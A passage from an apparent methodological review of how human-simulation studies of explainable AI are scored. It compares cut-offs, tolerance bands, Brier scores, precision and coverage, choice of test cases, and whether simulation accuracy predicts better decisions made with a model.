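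### What a cut-off of 0.5 hides

A tolerance band is centred on the model's output, so a guess inside it is always fairly close. With a fixed cut-off, a guess can count as right even when it is far from the output. In the worksheet study by Slack and colleagues, all that mattered was which side of 0.5 a participant's result fell on.

Suppose the model gives 0.51. A participant who makes a serious mistake and calculates 0.95 marks "Yes" and is correct, despite an error of 0.44. Another who rounds badly and calculates 0.49 marks "No" and is wrong, with an error of only 0.02.

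Accuracy therefore depends on how close the model's outputs are to the cut-off as well as on how well people can calculate them. Suppose a participant's answers vary around the model's output in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average absolute error is then about 0.08 for every input, but accuracy changes a great deal:

| Model's output | Participant marks "Yes" |
|---|---|
| 0.51 | 54% |
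| 0.55 | 69% |
| 0.60 | 84% |
| 0.70 | 98% |

A researcher would conclude that this person was almost guessing if they picked inputs with outputs near 0.5, but simulating the model almost perfectly if they picked inputs with outputs near 0.7. Comparing accuracy between models is therefore risky when their outputs lie at different distances from the cut-off.

Cut-offs can also hide mistakes inside a calculation. At several points on the neural-network worksheet, participants had to replace a negative total with zero. In Slack and colleagues' printed example, the three totals that feed the last step are about −0.8, −221 and −85, so all three become zero. The final total is −4.78, which gives an output of about 0.01. Someone who calculated −121 instead of −221 would still get everything after that step right. This is partly because the network itself discards the size of negative totals, but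 it makes a correct "No" poor evidence of correct arithmetic.

Ignoring small errors is sometimes useful. To simplify the task, Slack and colleagues used 2.7 in place of the constant e (about 2.718) in the last formula on the worksheet. This slightly changes the calculated output but never moves it across 0.5, so it doesn't make any answer wrong.

The researchers could also have scored the distance between each participant's last total and the correct one, since the survey software evidently stored the numbers people typed in. That distance would show whether a wrong answer came from a dropped minus sign or from giving up. This isn't possible for decision trees, because participants followed branches and never calculated a number.

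### How many more participants a band needs

Turning errors into right or wrong answers throws away information, so a study usually needs more people to detect the same effect. The size of the loss is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose each person gives one answer, the measured quantity follows a bell curve with the same spread in two groups, and an explanation shifts the average slightly. If a cut-off puts a share p of people on one side, the efficiency of the yes-or-no score is

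efficiency = φ(z)² / (p(1 − p))

where z is the distance from the average to the cut-off in standard deviations and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. An efficiency of 0.5 means that the study needs twice as many people. The last column below shows the chance of detecting an effect that the full measurements would detect 80% of the time.

| Share on one side of the cut-off | People needed for every 100 with full measurements | Chance of detecting the effect |
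|---|---|---|
| 50% | 157 | 61% |
| 80% | 204 | 50% |
| 90% | 292 | 37% |
| 95% | 447 | 26% |

Even with the cut-off in the middle, which is the best place for it, the efficiency is only 2/π, or about 64%. It falls further as the cut-off moves outwards, because almost everyone then gets the same score.

Absolute errors usually don't follow a bell curve, since they can't be negative and often include a few very large values. An exponential distribution, which has many small errors and steadily fewer large ones, may be a better approximation. If x is the width of the band divided by the mean error, the efficiency becomes

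efficiency = x² / (eˣ − 1)

This peaks at about 65%, when the band is 1.6 times the mean error. In the King County study, the 10% band for an average house was about a fifth to a third of the mean error people made without an explanation. If the errors were roughly exponential, an analysis based on this band would have needed 3.5 to 5 times as many participants, so Bo and colleagues were probably right to use the band only for the bonus.

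Scoring guesses as right or wrong loses less information when each person answers many questions, because each person's score is then a percentage and not a single yes or no. Suppose everyone makes ten guesses, stable differences between people account for half the variation in error, and the errors follow a bell curve with the cut-off between right and wrong at its middle. The study then needs 14% more people than one that uses numerical error, compared with 57% more if each person makes only one guess. Collecting more guesses from each participant may therefore cost less than recruiting more participants.

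A band can even be the more sensitive measure if wild guesses cause most of the variation. For example, an explanation might reduce the typical miss from $60,000 to $20,000, while one person in ten, with or without the explanation, misses by $520,000. If each person made one guess, a comparison of mean errors would need about 250 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With a band of $50,000, 90% of the people given the explanation would be correct and nobody in the other group would be, so ten people per group would nearly always be enough. With a band of $100,000, however, both groups would score 90% and the improvement would not show. The advantage therefore depends on knowing roughly where the errors will fall, which researchers can learn from a pilot study. Comparing medians would also reduce the influence of wild guesses, without needing a band.

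### When the decision has a threshold of its own

A cut-off makes sense if people will act on the model's output in an all-or-nothing way. If a bank refuses every loan application that scores below 0.5, an adviser who wants to warn clients about a refusal only needs to predict whether the score will be below 0.5, since a client who scores 0.2 is refused just like one who scores 0.3. Similarly, if a lender accepts any valuation within 10% of its own model's price, counting predictions within 10% as correct measures what a surveyor needs to get right.

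Bo and colleagues screened participants by asking them to read the Explainer's estimate off the screen, and accepted any answer within 10%. They needed only a yes-or-no decision about whether each person understood the display well enough to take part.

The defence lawyer whom Slack and colleagues had in mind is a harder case. If a court treats everyone above 0.5 as high risk, then which side of 0.5 the client's score falls on matters most. But the lawyer may also want to argue that a small change in the client's circumstances would have changed the result. That argument is strong if the score is 0.51 and weak if it is 0.95. A lawyer who calculated 0.95 when the score was 0.51 would get full marks in the study but might drop a good argument.

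It is better to ask participants for a number even when the decision has a threshold, because researchers can't recover the number from a yes or no. They can convert a number to a yes or no later, and try a different cut-off if the bank or the court changes its policy. The exceptions are when the model outputs only a class or when asking for a number would make the task much harder.

### Asking for probabilities instead

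When a model outputs a class, there is no numerical distance between a participant's prediction and the model's output, but participants can still say how sure they are. Instead of answering "Yes", a participant might give a 70% chance that the model will output "Yes". This probability describes the participant's own uncertainty, unlike those in *ALMANACS*, which describe the model's output.

The usual way to score such answers is the Brier score,

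(q − o)²

where q is the probability that the participant gave to "Yes", and o is 1 if the model said "Yes" and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An answer of 90% scores 0.01 if the model says "Yes" and 0.81 if it says "No", and an answer of 50% always scores 0.25.

The square is there to encourage honest answers. If a participant believes that the chance of "Yes" is p but reports q, the expected score is

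p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the answer, and the second is smallest when q equals p, so participants do best by reporting what they believe. Without the square, someone who believed the chance was 70% would have an expected score of 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, so they would do better by exaggerating.

The Brier score can separate people whom accuracy treats as equal. Each of these three participants is right on 70 of 100 questions with two possible answers:

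| Participant | Accuracy | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a 70% chance to the chosen answer every time | 70% | 0.21 |
| Gives a 99% chance to the chosen answer every time | 70% | 0.29 |
| Is certain of 40 answers and says 50% for the other 60 | 70% | 0.15 |

The third participant knows which outputs are predictable and gets the best score. The second is so overconfident that answering 50% every time would have scored better. This matters because explanations can make people more confident without making them much more accurate, as happened in the study by Hong and Roth. Suppose an explanation raises accuracy from 62% to 63% and people's stated confidence from 70% to 90%. The Brier score then worsens from 0.24 to 0.31.

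A similar method works for prices. A participant can divide 100 percentage points among the prices on the scale, and the ranked probability score takes near misses into account. For each price on the scale, it compares the chance the participant gave to the model's price being that low or lower with 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't. It then squares these differences and adds them up. If a participant puts all 100 points on one price, the score is the number of steps between that price and the model's, so it extends simulation error. The person who gave 40% to $500,000, 30% to $900,000 and 30% to $1m would get an expected score of 1.17 steps of $100,000, compared with 1.9 for their best single guess. They also wouldn't have to decide whether to report the mode or the median.

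Despite these advantages, participants would have more work to do, because the apartment scale would give them up to 31 probabilities to consider for each of ten apartments. A coarser scale would reduce that number. In two of Dietvorst's supplementary studies, participants used an online tool to spread their beliefs over seven possible outcomes, so the task is manageable at least for one event at a time. But Hu and Simmons (2025) found that different methods of asking people for their beliefs produce different distributions, so the tool could affect the score.

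People who aren't used to probabilities may also say 50% when they have no idea, or 100% when they are only fairly sure. The score then partly measures how well they handle probabilities. Paying people for good scores helps only to a limited extent, because the penalty for a slightly dishonest answer is tiny. If a perfect answer earns £1 and each Brier point costs £1, someone who believes 70% and reports 80% loses only a penny on average.

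When a model has two possible outputs, a reasonable compromise is to ask participants which output they expect and then how confident they are, with a short list of choices such as 50%, 60%, 75%, 90% and 99%. The apartment study already asked for confidence on a five-point scale, but its ends had verbal labels, so researchers can't tell what probability a participant meant by a 4. Choosing a percentage would take no longer, and researchers could calculate both accuracy and the Brier score from the same responses.

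## Which cases count towards the score

Participants can show how unsure they are by stating a probability. Some studies instead let them answer "I don't know", and the researchers must then decide whether to count that case as wrong, give it partial credit or leave it out of the average. Both this decision and the choice of test cases can change which explanation looks best.

### When participants may decline

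People who are unsure what a model will output can usually run it instead of guessing, but people who are wrongly confident won't check. A forced guess also hides whether a person knew the answer or guessed at random. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, therefore scored people only on the cases they felt able to predict. Precision is the share of those predictions that are correct, and coverage is the share of all cases that the person predicts. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, had already proposed both measures, along with the effort a prediction takes.

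The same two measures define the explanations that the 2018 paper introduced, the Anchor rules that Hase and Bansal later tested. For a rule A that holds for an input x,

precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x) | A holds for z)

coverage(A) = P(A holds for z)

where z is a random variation of x. The rule counts as an anchor if its precision is very likely to be at least 95%, and the method looks for the anchor with the highest coverage. For example, if a film review contains the words "not" and "bad", the model almost always rates it positive. A reader who meets a review without those words knows that the rule doesn't apply. LIME's feature weights come with no such boundary, so readers may apply them where they don't hold.

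The user study had 26 participants, all students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. They predicted whether one model would put a person's income above $50,000 and whether another would predict that a released prisoner would be re-arrested. For each model, they saw ten outputs without explanations and predicted ten new cases, then predicted ten more after one explanation and another ten after a second. Their instructions were to answer only if they were very confident. Each person had LIME for one model and Anchor for the other, so about 13 people used each combination of model and explanation method.

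| Task and explanations seen | Precision | Coverage | Right, of all cases | Wrong, of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, none | 54.8% | 79.6% | 44% | 36% |
| Income, one LIME | 68.3% | 89.2% | 61% | 28% |
| Income, one Anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% | 43% | 0% |
| Income, two LIME | 89.9% | 78.5% | 71% | 8% |
| Income, two Anchor | 87.4% | 62.3% | 54% | 8% |
| Re-arrest, none | 83.1% | 63.5% | 53% | 11% |
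| Re-arrest, one LIME | 98.1% | 55.4% | 54% | 1% |
| Re-arrest, one Anchor | 97.8% | 24.6% | 24% | 1% |
| Re-arrest, two LIME | 72.9% | 63.1% | 46% | 17% |
| Re-arrest, two Anchor | 95.8% | 45.4% | 43% | 2% |

The last two columns are approximate because they come from multiplying the published averages. They show that people with LIME gave more right answers in all four comparisons, a result the paper doesn't discuss. People with LIME also gave more right answers in two further tasks, in which participants predicted how a system would answer questions about an image. Precision in those tasks was 93% and 99% with Anchor and 58% and 76% with LIME, but people with LIME attempted about twice as many questions.

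Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that Anchor leads to more precise predictions with less effort, and most of their results support this. But if every "I don't know" on the income and re-arrest tasks had been replaced by a coin toss, Anchor would have been ahead in two of the four comparisons and LIME in the other two. Anchor, LIME or neither can therefore come out ahead in the same experiment, depending on how unanswered cases are scored.

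### Precision for explanations in words

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, adapted precision to explanations written by language models. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 questions and collected the models' explanations. Then they had language models write related questions that a reader could probably answer from each explanation. Annotators decided whether the explanation implied an answer to each new question, and any question without an implied answer dropped out. For the questions that remain,

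precision = the share for which the implied answer matches the model's actual answer

generality = 1 − the average similarity between two of the questions

An explanation has higher generality when it applies to more varied questions. The similarity between questions can be measured by the share of words they have in common. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the explanation "Humans do not consume meat" determines the answer to both "Do Christians consume meat?" and "Do kids consume meat?" Leaving out "do", these questions contain four different words and share two, so their similarity is 0.5. An explanation that determined the answers to only these two questions would have a generality of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

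On yes-or-no factual questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4, compared with 50% for guessing. In one case, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority countries don't commonly eat pork, but then answered that pork belly wasn't hard to find there. Newer models' explanations still lead to wrong predictions. Mayne and colleagues had five LLMs predict a model's answers after reading its explanations, and all five were wrong in 7.7% of cases for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier precision figures.

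About 41% of the factual questions did not count because the explanation implied no answer, and an explanation loses no precision or generality for this. An explanation that implies answers to only two of ten questions still gets a perfect generality score of 1 if those two questions have no words in common. Generality is therefore a poor measure of how many questions an explanation covers. Precision and generality were also almost uncorrelated.

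Annotators also disagreed about which questions should count. One explanation compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans. Some annotators thought it implied an answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?" because it showed that the model compares lifespans. Others thought it didn't, because it never mentioned turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues told annotators to ask whether the explanation logically implies an answer, using common sense to fill gaps, but agreement on the factual questions was still only 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

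### Twenty answers or a hundred

Hase and Bansal made participants answer every question so that their scores would not favour "overly niche explanations". Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a rule repeating every detail of one input is always a valid anchor but is almost useless for predicting anything else. In their example, a man's probability of a high income was 0.57, close to the model's cut-off, and his anchor needed nine conditions, including his age range, race, occupation and marital status.

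In tests with simulated users, the average Anchor rule for one neural network applied to 1.1% of the re-arrest cases and had a precision of 93.4%. Someone who knew only that rule would score high on precision but could not use it to predict the model's output in about 99% of cases. Showing people several rules increases coverage. For a different model of re-arrest, a single rule covered 4.8% of cases on average, while ten rules chosen to apply to different cases covered about half.

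Suppose one group answers 20 of 100 cases and gets 95% of them right, while another group answers all 100 and gets 75% right.

| Summary | Answers 20 | Answers 100 | Better group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 95% | 75% | Answers 20 |
| Coverage | 20% | 100% | Answers 100 |
| Right answers | 19 | 75 | Answers 100 |
| Wrong answers | 1 | 25 | Answers 20 |
| Right answers, with half a point for each unanswered case | 59 | 75 | Answers 100 |
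| Right answers minus five points for each wrong one | 14 | −50 | Answers 20 |

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses c points, the group that answers only some cases scores 19 − c and the group that answers everything scores 75 − 25c. The second group scores higher when c is below about 2.3. A researcher who reports only precision in effect assumes that unanswered cases deserve no penalty, however many there are.

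The two groups may know exactly the same things. If the second group is also 95% right on the 20 cases that the first group answered, it has 19 right answers there and 56 on the other 80, which is 70% of those 80. The first group might have done equally well on them if it had answered. With a penalty of c for a wrong answer, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c), so a group that is more cautious, or that imagines a larger penalty, will have higher precision without understanding the model any better.

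One solution is to compare coverage at equal precision. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with simulated users, who used LIME only when its estimate passed a threshold. They tuned the threshold until LIME was as precise as Anchor. LIME then covered more cases in five of the nine combinations of data and model, and Anchor covered more in the other four. As they point out, real users couldn't tune a threshold like this. Researchers can more easily ask people for an answer and a confidence rating in every case, then calculate precision for the most confident 20% of answers, the most confident 50%, and all of them, to see whether one explanation is better at every level.

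### The same questions scored in three ways

In Hong and Roth's study, 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers to changed questions. Participants who had no idea had to guess, choose the lowest confidence rating and say that they had no idea. Only the LLM simulators could decline to answer, and a declined question counted as wrong.

Explanations raised people's accuracy by only two points. On average they raised the accuracy of the weaker simulator, GPT-3.5, by about 30 points, and that of the stronger one, GPT-4.1, by about 15. These averages cover explanations from three models, but the scoring rule probably accounts for much of the difference between people and LLMs. Here is GPT-4.1 predicting GPT-4's answers with and without GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning, averaged over the seven kinds of question:

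| How declined questions count | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As wrong | 54% | 70% | 16 points |
| As half right | 72% | 79% | 7 points |
| Not at all | 84% | 86% | 2 points |

(The published figures for justifications that GPT-4 wrote after answering include an accuracy higher than the share of questions attempted, which is impossible, so they are no use for this comparison.)

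GPT-4.1 attempted 64% of the questions without the reasoning and 81% with it. On the questions it attempted, its accuracy was two points higher with the reasoning, about the same gain as the human participants'. This may understate the benefit, because the extra questions it attempted with the reasoning were probably harder. The gain is 16 points if declined questions count as wrong, but that figure is misleading because people who have to guess get about half of their guesses right, while a simulator that declines gets no credit.

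The simulators also predicted people's answers poorly. On the questions that both answered, the weaker simulator and the human participants gave the same yes-or-no answer 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them, compared with 50% for random guessing. The breakdown by question type implies about 57% agreement for the stronger simulator, with or without explanations.

### Seven ways to change a question

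Hong and Roth's participants saw 50 original questions, each with seven changed versions. Language models wrote three of these freely, and the other four followed fixed recipes. The table also shows the score someone would get by always predicting that GPT-4 would repeat its original answer. That column uses Hong and Roth's published rates of changed answers for the full question sets, so it's only a rough guide to the 50 questions in the human study.

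| How the question changed | Repeating the original answer | People without explanations | People with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 wrote a related question | 50% | 56% | 54% |
| GPT-4 wrote one | 48% | 46% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 wrote one | 48% | 58% | 58% |
| New assumption ("If global sea level were 4,000 meters higher…") | 47% | 36% | 40% |
| Added context ("Given that this animal is a large wild tiger…") | 65% | 76% | 82% |
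| Different word ("car" becomes "sports car") | 60% | 76% | 80% |
| Different quantity ("all birds" becomes "some birds") | 60% | 82% | 84% |

Without explanations, accuracy ranged from 36% to 82%. A study that used only the last three kinds of question would have reported 78% accuracy and a four-point gain from explanations, while one that used only the questions that language models wrote freely would have reported 53% and no gain. Readers of the second study would conclude that people can hardly predict GPT-4, even though the model, the participants and the explanations were the same. With 100 answers per kind, the differences in gain are too small to interpret, but the differences in baseline accuracy are much too large to be due to chance.

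Participants did little better than chance on the freely written questions, which is surprising because the instructions asked the language models for follow-up questions whose answers they could "confidently guess" from the original answer. Participants probably did worse than chance on the questions with a new assumption. GPT-4 wrote these to make the correct answer change, and its own answer changed about half the time, so participants seem to have misjudged when its answer would change.

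### Repeating the original answer

People tend to predict a model's answers to changed questions well when the answer usually stays the same. Several of Hong and Roth's participants wrote that they expected the same answer because the two questions were so similar. This strategy is sensible, but it requires no understanding of why the model gave its answer.

The strategy becomes more successful as changes in the output become rarer. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, compared a model's answers to questions with and without a hint, such as a claim that a professor favours one option. One set of hints changed the answers of the model gpt-oss-120b 35% of the time, and another set only 16% of the time. Someone who always predicts no change would score 65% on the first set and 84% on the second. Hase and Potts therefore used a different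 score for these cases:

G-mean = √(accuracy when the answer changed × accuracy when it stayed the same)

Always predicting no change scores 0 on this measure, because the first factor is 0. Someone who is right 70% of the time on both kinds of case scores 0.7, however rare the changes are.

LLM simulators can also make the opposite mistake, predicting a change when the model's answer stays the same. In Mayne and colleagues' study, Qwen3-32B did this in 38.8% of the unchanged cases, and explanations reduced the rate to 20.4%. Hong and Roth, however, found that explanations usually made their simulators repeat the original answer less often. Whether repeating the original answer more often raises accuracy depends on how often the output changes in the test set, so studies should report accuracy separately for changed and unchanged outputs.

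### When there is little left to gain

If people can already predict nearly every case, an explanation can't raise their accuracy much, which is called a ceiling effect. Suppose people get 90 of 100 cases right because they are obvious, and score 50% on the other ten, for 95% overall. An explanation that raises their accuracy on the ten hard cases to 90% adds only four points to the overall score, but would add 40 points on a test of only those ten cases.

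Hong and Roth use ceiling effects to explain why the stronger simulator benefited less than the weaker one, and this is convincing in some cases. GPT-4.1 attempted 96% of the questions with added context and correctly predicted 82% of GPT-4's answers before it saw the reasoning. The reasoning then added only one point.

Room for improvement explains people's results less well. Their largest gain, six points, was on questions with added context, where they already scored 76%. On freely written questions, they could have gained more than 40 points but gained none. Another possible reason, suggested by their written justifications, is that explanations often didn't mention the condition that had changed. One participant noted that GPT-4's explanation depended on "if all conditions align" and couldn't tell whether the answer would stay the same if those conditions changed.

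Replacing easy cases with harder ones avoids the ceiling effect, but it also changes what the study measures. If people can predict 95% of a model's ordinary outputs unaided, that is a useful fact about the model, and a study that leaves out the easy cases won't show it.

### Edits that make no sense

Hard cases are easy to generate automatically, but some are inputs that no one would submit. Hase and Bansal's edited version of the "bittersweet" review reads in full "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events." They acknowledged that no real review would be worded like this, but kept such cases because a model has to output something for any input and they wanted to cover all of its possible behaviour.

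That is reasonable for testing whether a model can handle garbled text. But a participant who can't understand the review has little basis for a prediction, so a wrong one doesn't show that the explanation failed.

Mayne and colleagues found similar problems when they applied an earlier method to medical and employment records. Changing one fact at a time produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later, and an executive who earned less than $3,000 a month. To avoid this, they took their changed cases from real records that differed from the original in at most two features.

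Using real cases also introduces bias, because the method skips any record with fewer than ten such neighbours. The test is therefore less likely to include patients with unusual combinations of symptoms, who may be the ones for whom a doctor most needs an explanation.

For Qwen3-32B, explanations also achieved a smaller share of the possible gain as the changed cases moved further from the original. An example that Mayne and colleagues take from Chen and colleagues shows why. A model's explanation for its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea compares their weights. To predict whether the model will also answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a reader needs to know what weight it assigns to a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't mention.

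### Ordinary cases or the model's mistakes

A study can draw its cases at random from the inputs a model receives in ordinary use. Its average score then estimates how often similar people would predict the model correctly in practice. But if the model is usually right, the study will reveal little about how well people predict the model's mistakes. If a model errs on 5% of inputs, 200 random cases will contain about ten errors. If people predict half of those errors correctly, the margin of error on that 50% is about 31 percentage points either way, even if every answer comes from a different person.

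Choosing 100 errors and 100 correct outputs reduces this margin to about 10 points. Such a study can support the claim that people recognise when the model will be wrong, which is what someone who checks its outputs needs. But its overall average is not a forecast for ordinary use. Suppose people correctly predict 90% of the model's right outputs and 40% of its errors. They score 65% on the balanced test set, but would score

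0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 40% = 87.5%

on ordinary cases.

The calculation assumes that people would make the same predictions in both settings, and they may not. Hase and Bansal used a screening test to check that participants understood the balancing, so participants knew that the model was wrong on half the forward cases. They had good reason to expect mistakes more often than in ordinary use, where the model was wrong on fewer than one input in five.

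Hase and Potts used a language model to generate changed questions, and kept only those for which the model under study and the LLM simulator disagreed about the correct answer. When there are two possible answers, a simulator that gives its own answer will always be wrong, so it has to use the explanation. This is a demanding test of whether explanations can correct a reader's expectations, but the questions were selected to surprise that simulator, and a person might find many of the model's answers obvious.

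The choice of cases may explain why two recent studies reached different conclusions about Qwen3-8B. Mayne and colleagues found that the model's explanations raised simulators' accuracy from 72.2% to 80.3% on routine classification questions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested the model on unusual behaviour and mistakes in response to open-ended prompts, and found that its explanations did not help any of five simulators. After the researchers trained the model to explain itself, its explanations helped the weak simulators but made the strong ones less accurate, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. The two studies also used different simulators and asked for different kinds of prediction, which may also have contributed to the different results. Still, a good result on routine classifications is weak evidence that explanations will help when a model behaves unusually.

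Even an average over routine cases can hide a failure. Across the seven datasets that Mayne and colleagues used, explanations from Gemma 3 12B achieved 34% of the possible gain. On dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit, the figure was −30%, so simulators did worse with the explanations than without them. The overall figure weights each dataset equally, which doesn't match any real user's needs. Chen and colleagues say a model's users and developers should decide which cases they care about. They can do this after a study is finished only if the study reports results for each kind of case.

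## Whether the score reflects useful understanding

In a simulation study, people predict a model's output before they see it, whereas in ordinary use they see the output and have to decide what to do with it. A simulation score is more valuable if the people who do well on it also make better decisions with the model. The apartment experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues can test this, because participants also gave their own estimate of each apartment's price after seeing the model's.

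### Following the model on ordinary apartments

On the ten ordinary test apartments, the model's prices were closer on average to the sale prices than participants' estimates, so people would have done better by copying the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected participants to follow the model more closely when they could simulate it easily. They had preregistered a comparison between the two-feature model with visible weights and the eight-feature model with hidden weights. Participants who saw the two-feature model had a simulation error $107,000 lower, but they deviated from the model's prices by about the same amount (p = 0.50). The second experiment, which divided the prices by ten, had the same result (p = 0.63).

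Deviation doesn't show whether people changed their minds. Someone whose estimate ends up near the model's price may have moved towards it or may have had that figure in mind already. The third experiment, with 1,000 new participants, therefore collected estimates for all twelve apartments before introducing the model, and measured

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

where u₁ is a person's first estimate, m is the model's price and u₂ is the person's final estimate. Someone who starts at $1.2m, sees that the model's price is $1.0m and moves to $1.1m has a weight of advice of 0.5. The two groups again did not differ significantly (p = 0.21).

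However, this comparison changes both whether people can see the weights and how many features the model has. The paper's full analysis also tests these separately, and in the third experiment visible weights raised the weight of advice (p = 0.001). The test statistics imply that people also followed the eight-feature models somewhat more, so the two effects opposed each other in the planned comparison. In the first experiment, visible weights had moved people slightly away from the model's price (p = 0.016). Seeing the weights may therefore affect how much people follow a model, but the effect doesn't match how well they can simulate it. The statistics also imply that people in the third experiment followed the visible eight-feature model most, though it had been the hardest to simulate in the first two.

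### Missing a large mistake

The last two test apartments tested whether people notice when the model is badly wrong. The researchers invented one of them, the 726-square-foot flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms that the model priced at about $1.5m. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights gave estimates closer to that price than people who could not (p = 0.003 and p < 0.001). The number of features mattered much less here, although it had a large effect on simulation error.

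An invented flat has no sale price, so nobody can say exactly how wrong these estimates were. The other flat, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, sold for $649,000, but the two models priced it at about $1.2m and $1.1m. People who had a model made larger errors on this flat than people who had none.

Visible weights seem to have made those errors even larger, but the results of the first experiment are puzzling. People who saw the weights were significantly further from the sale price (p < 0.001) but not significantly closer to the model's price (p = 0.24). Moving an estimate between the two prices away from one brings it closer to the other by the same amount, so the two tests should nearly agree. Either many estimates fell outside that range or one of the published figures is wrong.

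In the third experiment, the disadvantage of visible weights disappeared (p = 0.85 for the three-bathroom flat). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons, the first of which is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, participants could still see their guess of the model's price while they estimated the sale price, so someone who had simulated the model well would have had a figure near $1.5m in view. In the third, participants saw their own earlier valuation instead. If anchoring is the explanation, the simulation question itself made decisions worse, especially for the best simulators.

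The second reason is that a screen full of numbers may distract people from a flat's odd layout. Participants in the third experiment had already valued each flat without the model, which gave them a chance to notice the extra bathrooms.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, used only the two-feature model and didn't ask participants to simulate its prices. Half the participants saw a message in red when a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. As before, among those who didn't see the message, people shown the model's weights stayed closer to its excessive prices than people who weren't. This happened for both the 726-square-foot flat and an even more unusual one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet (p < 0.001 for each). Because participants hadn't simulated a price, anchoring on one can't fully explain the effect.

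With the message, the difference disappeared for the larger flat (p = 0.996) and was no longer significant for the smaller one (p = 0.10). The loss of significance is weak evidence by itself, but the test statistics imply that the message clearly reduced the gap for the larger flat, by about 2.6 standard errors. For the smaller flat, the reduction was only about 1.3 standard errors. Pointing out the odd layout probably helps people who can see the weights, though most of the evidence comes from the larger flat.

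To correct this kind of mistake, a person has to know that the model puts a large weight on bathrooms, notice that the flat has three of them, and realise that buyers would not pay $350,000 for each. A simulation test covers only the first. Knowing the weights can still help someone look for mistakes. The researchers designed the odd flats by working out from the weights where the model would fail.

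### Predicting an AI and deciding with its help

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a prediction task can stand in for real decisions. Participants saw photographs of 24 plates of food. In one experiment, 183 people predicted whether an AI would decide that fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. In the other, 102 people made that decision themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation and an explanation. The researchers wrote the AI's answers and made them wrong for a quarter of the plates.

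Each person who got explanations saw two types. One showed four similar plates, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the AI correctly, all plates | 64% | 64% |
| Predicted the AI correctly, faulty explanations | 40% | 41% |
| Decided correctly, AI right | 78% | 81% |
| Decided correctly, AI wrong | 63% | 48% |
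| Trust in the prediction task (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust in the decision task (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |

People overruled a wrong AI more often when they saw similar plates, but the results of the prediction task gave no sign of this. Buçinca and colleagues concluded that such tasks may not predict how people perform in realistic settings. They repeated both experiments and got the same main results, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

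Still, the performance results conflict less than the paper's title suggests. Averaged over all the plates, the two types of explanation tied in the decision task as well, so the results conflict only on the plates the AI got wrong. The reversals in trust and preference are more striking. In the prediction task, 62% preferred the AI with similar plates, while in the decision task, 63% preferred the one with ingredient lists. But these are ratings, so they show that opinions formed during a prediction task may not last, and provide little evidence about simulation accuracy.

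The prediction task was also a poor test of simulation. Participants could see the true fat content of each plate, and the AI was right 75% of the time. Anyone who ignored the explanations and gave the true answer would have scored 75%, 11 points above the average participant. A balanced test set would have removed this shortcut and might have revealed a difference between the two explanations. Because the study compared only two explanations, it can show that the tasks sometimes give conflicting results, but not how often.

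Buçinca and colleagues think attention explains the mismatch. People have to study an AI's explanation to predict the AI from it, but when making a decision they can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. The researchers also asked 11 people to think aloud during the decision task, which made them engage more with the explanations. Eight of them preferred similar plates, as did most participants in the prediction task. This fits the theory, but it is very little evidence.

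Decision tasks also have weaknesses. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of studies that measure reliance on AI, found that about a third of them used a simulated AI, as Buçinca and colleagues did. It also warned that online workers may not represent the people who would use a system in their jobs. People's decisions about the fat content of a meal may predict what a doctor will do no better than a simulation test does.

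### When prediction is the goal

One reply to this criticism is that simulation was never meant to measure reliance. Baer and colleagues distinguish their forward simulation task from studies in which people see the AI's output and decide whether to accept it. Someone who predicts a model perfectly could still rely on it too much or too little.

Some tasks only require people to predict a model's output. A defence lawyer, for example, can check a client's risk score without thinking the formula is any good. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mention field workers who apply a decision rule themselves. If a worker's answer differs from the rule's, the worker has made a mistake, and simulation error measures its size. In both examples people can consult the formula, so researchers should test them with it in view.

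Baer and colleagues call prediction a "minimal requirement" because, they argue, explanations that can't help people predict a model in a controlled setting are unlikely to improve their decisions in practice. If so, a simulation test would be a useful filter even for people who care only about decisions. The hotel-review study by Arora and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this argument.

### Changing the output without predicting it

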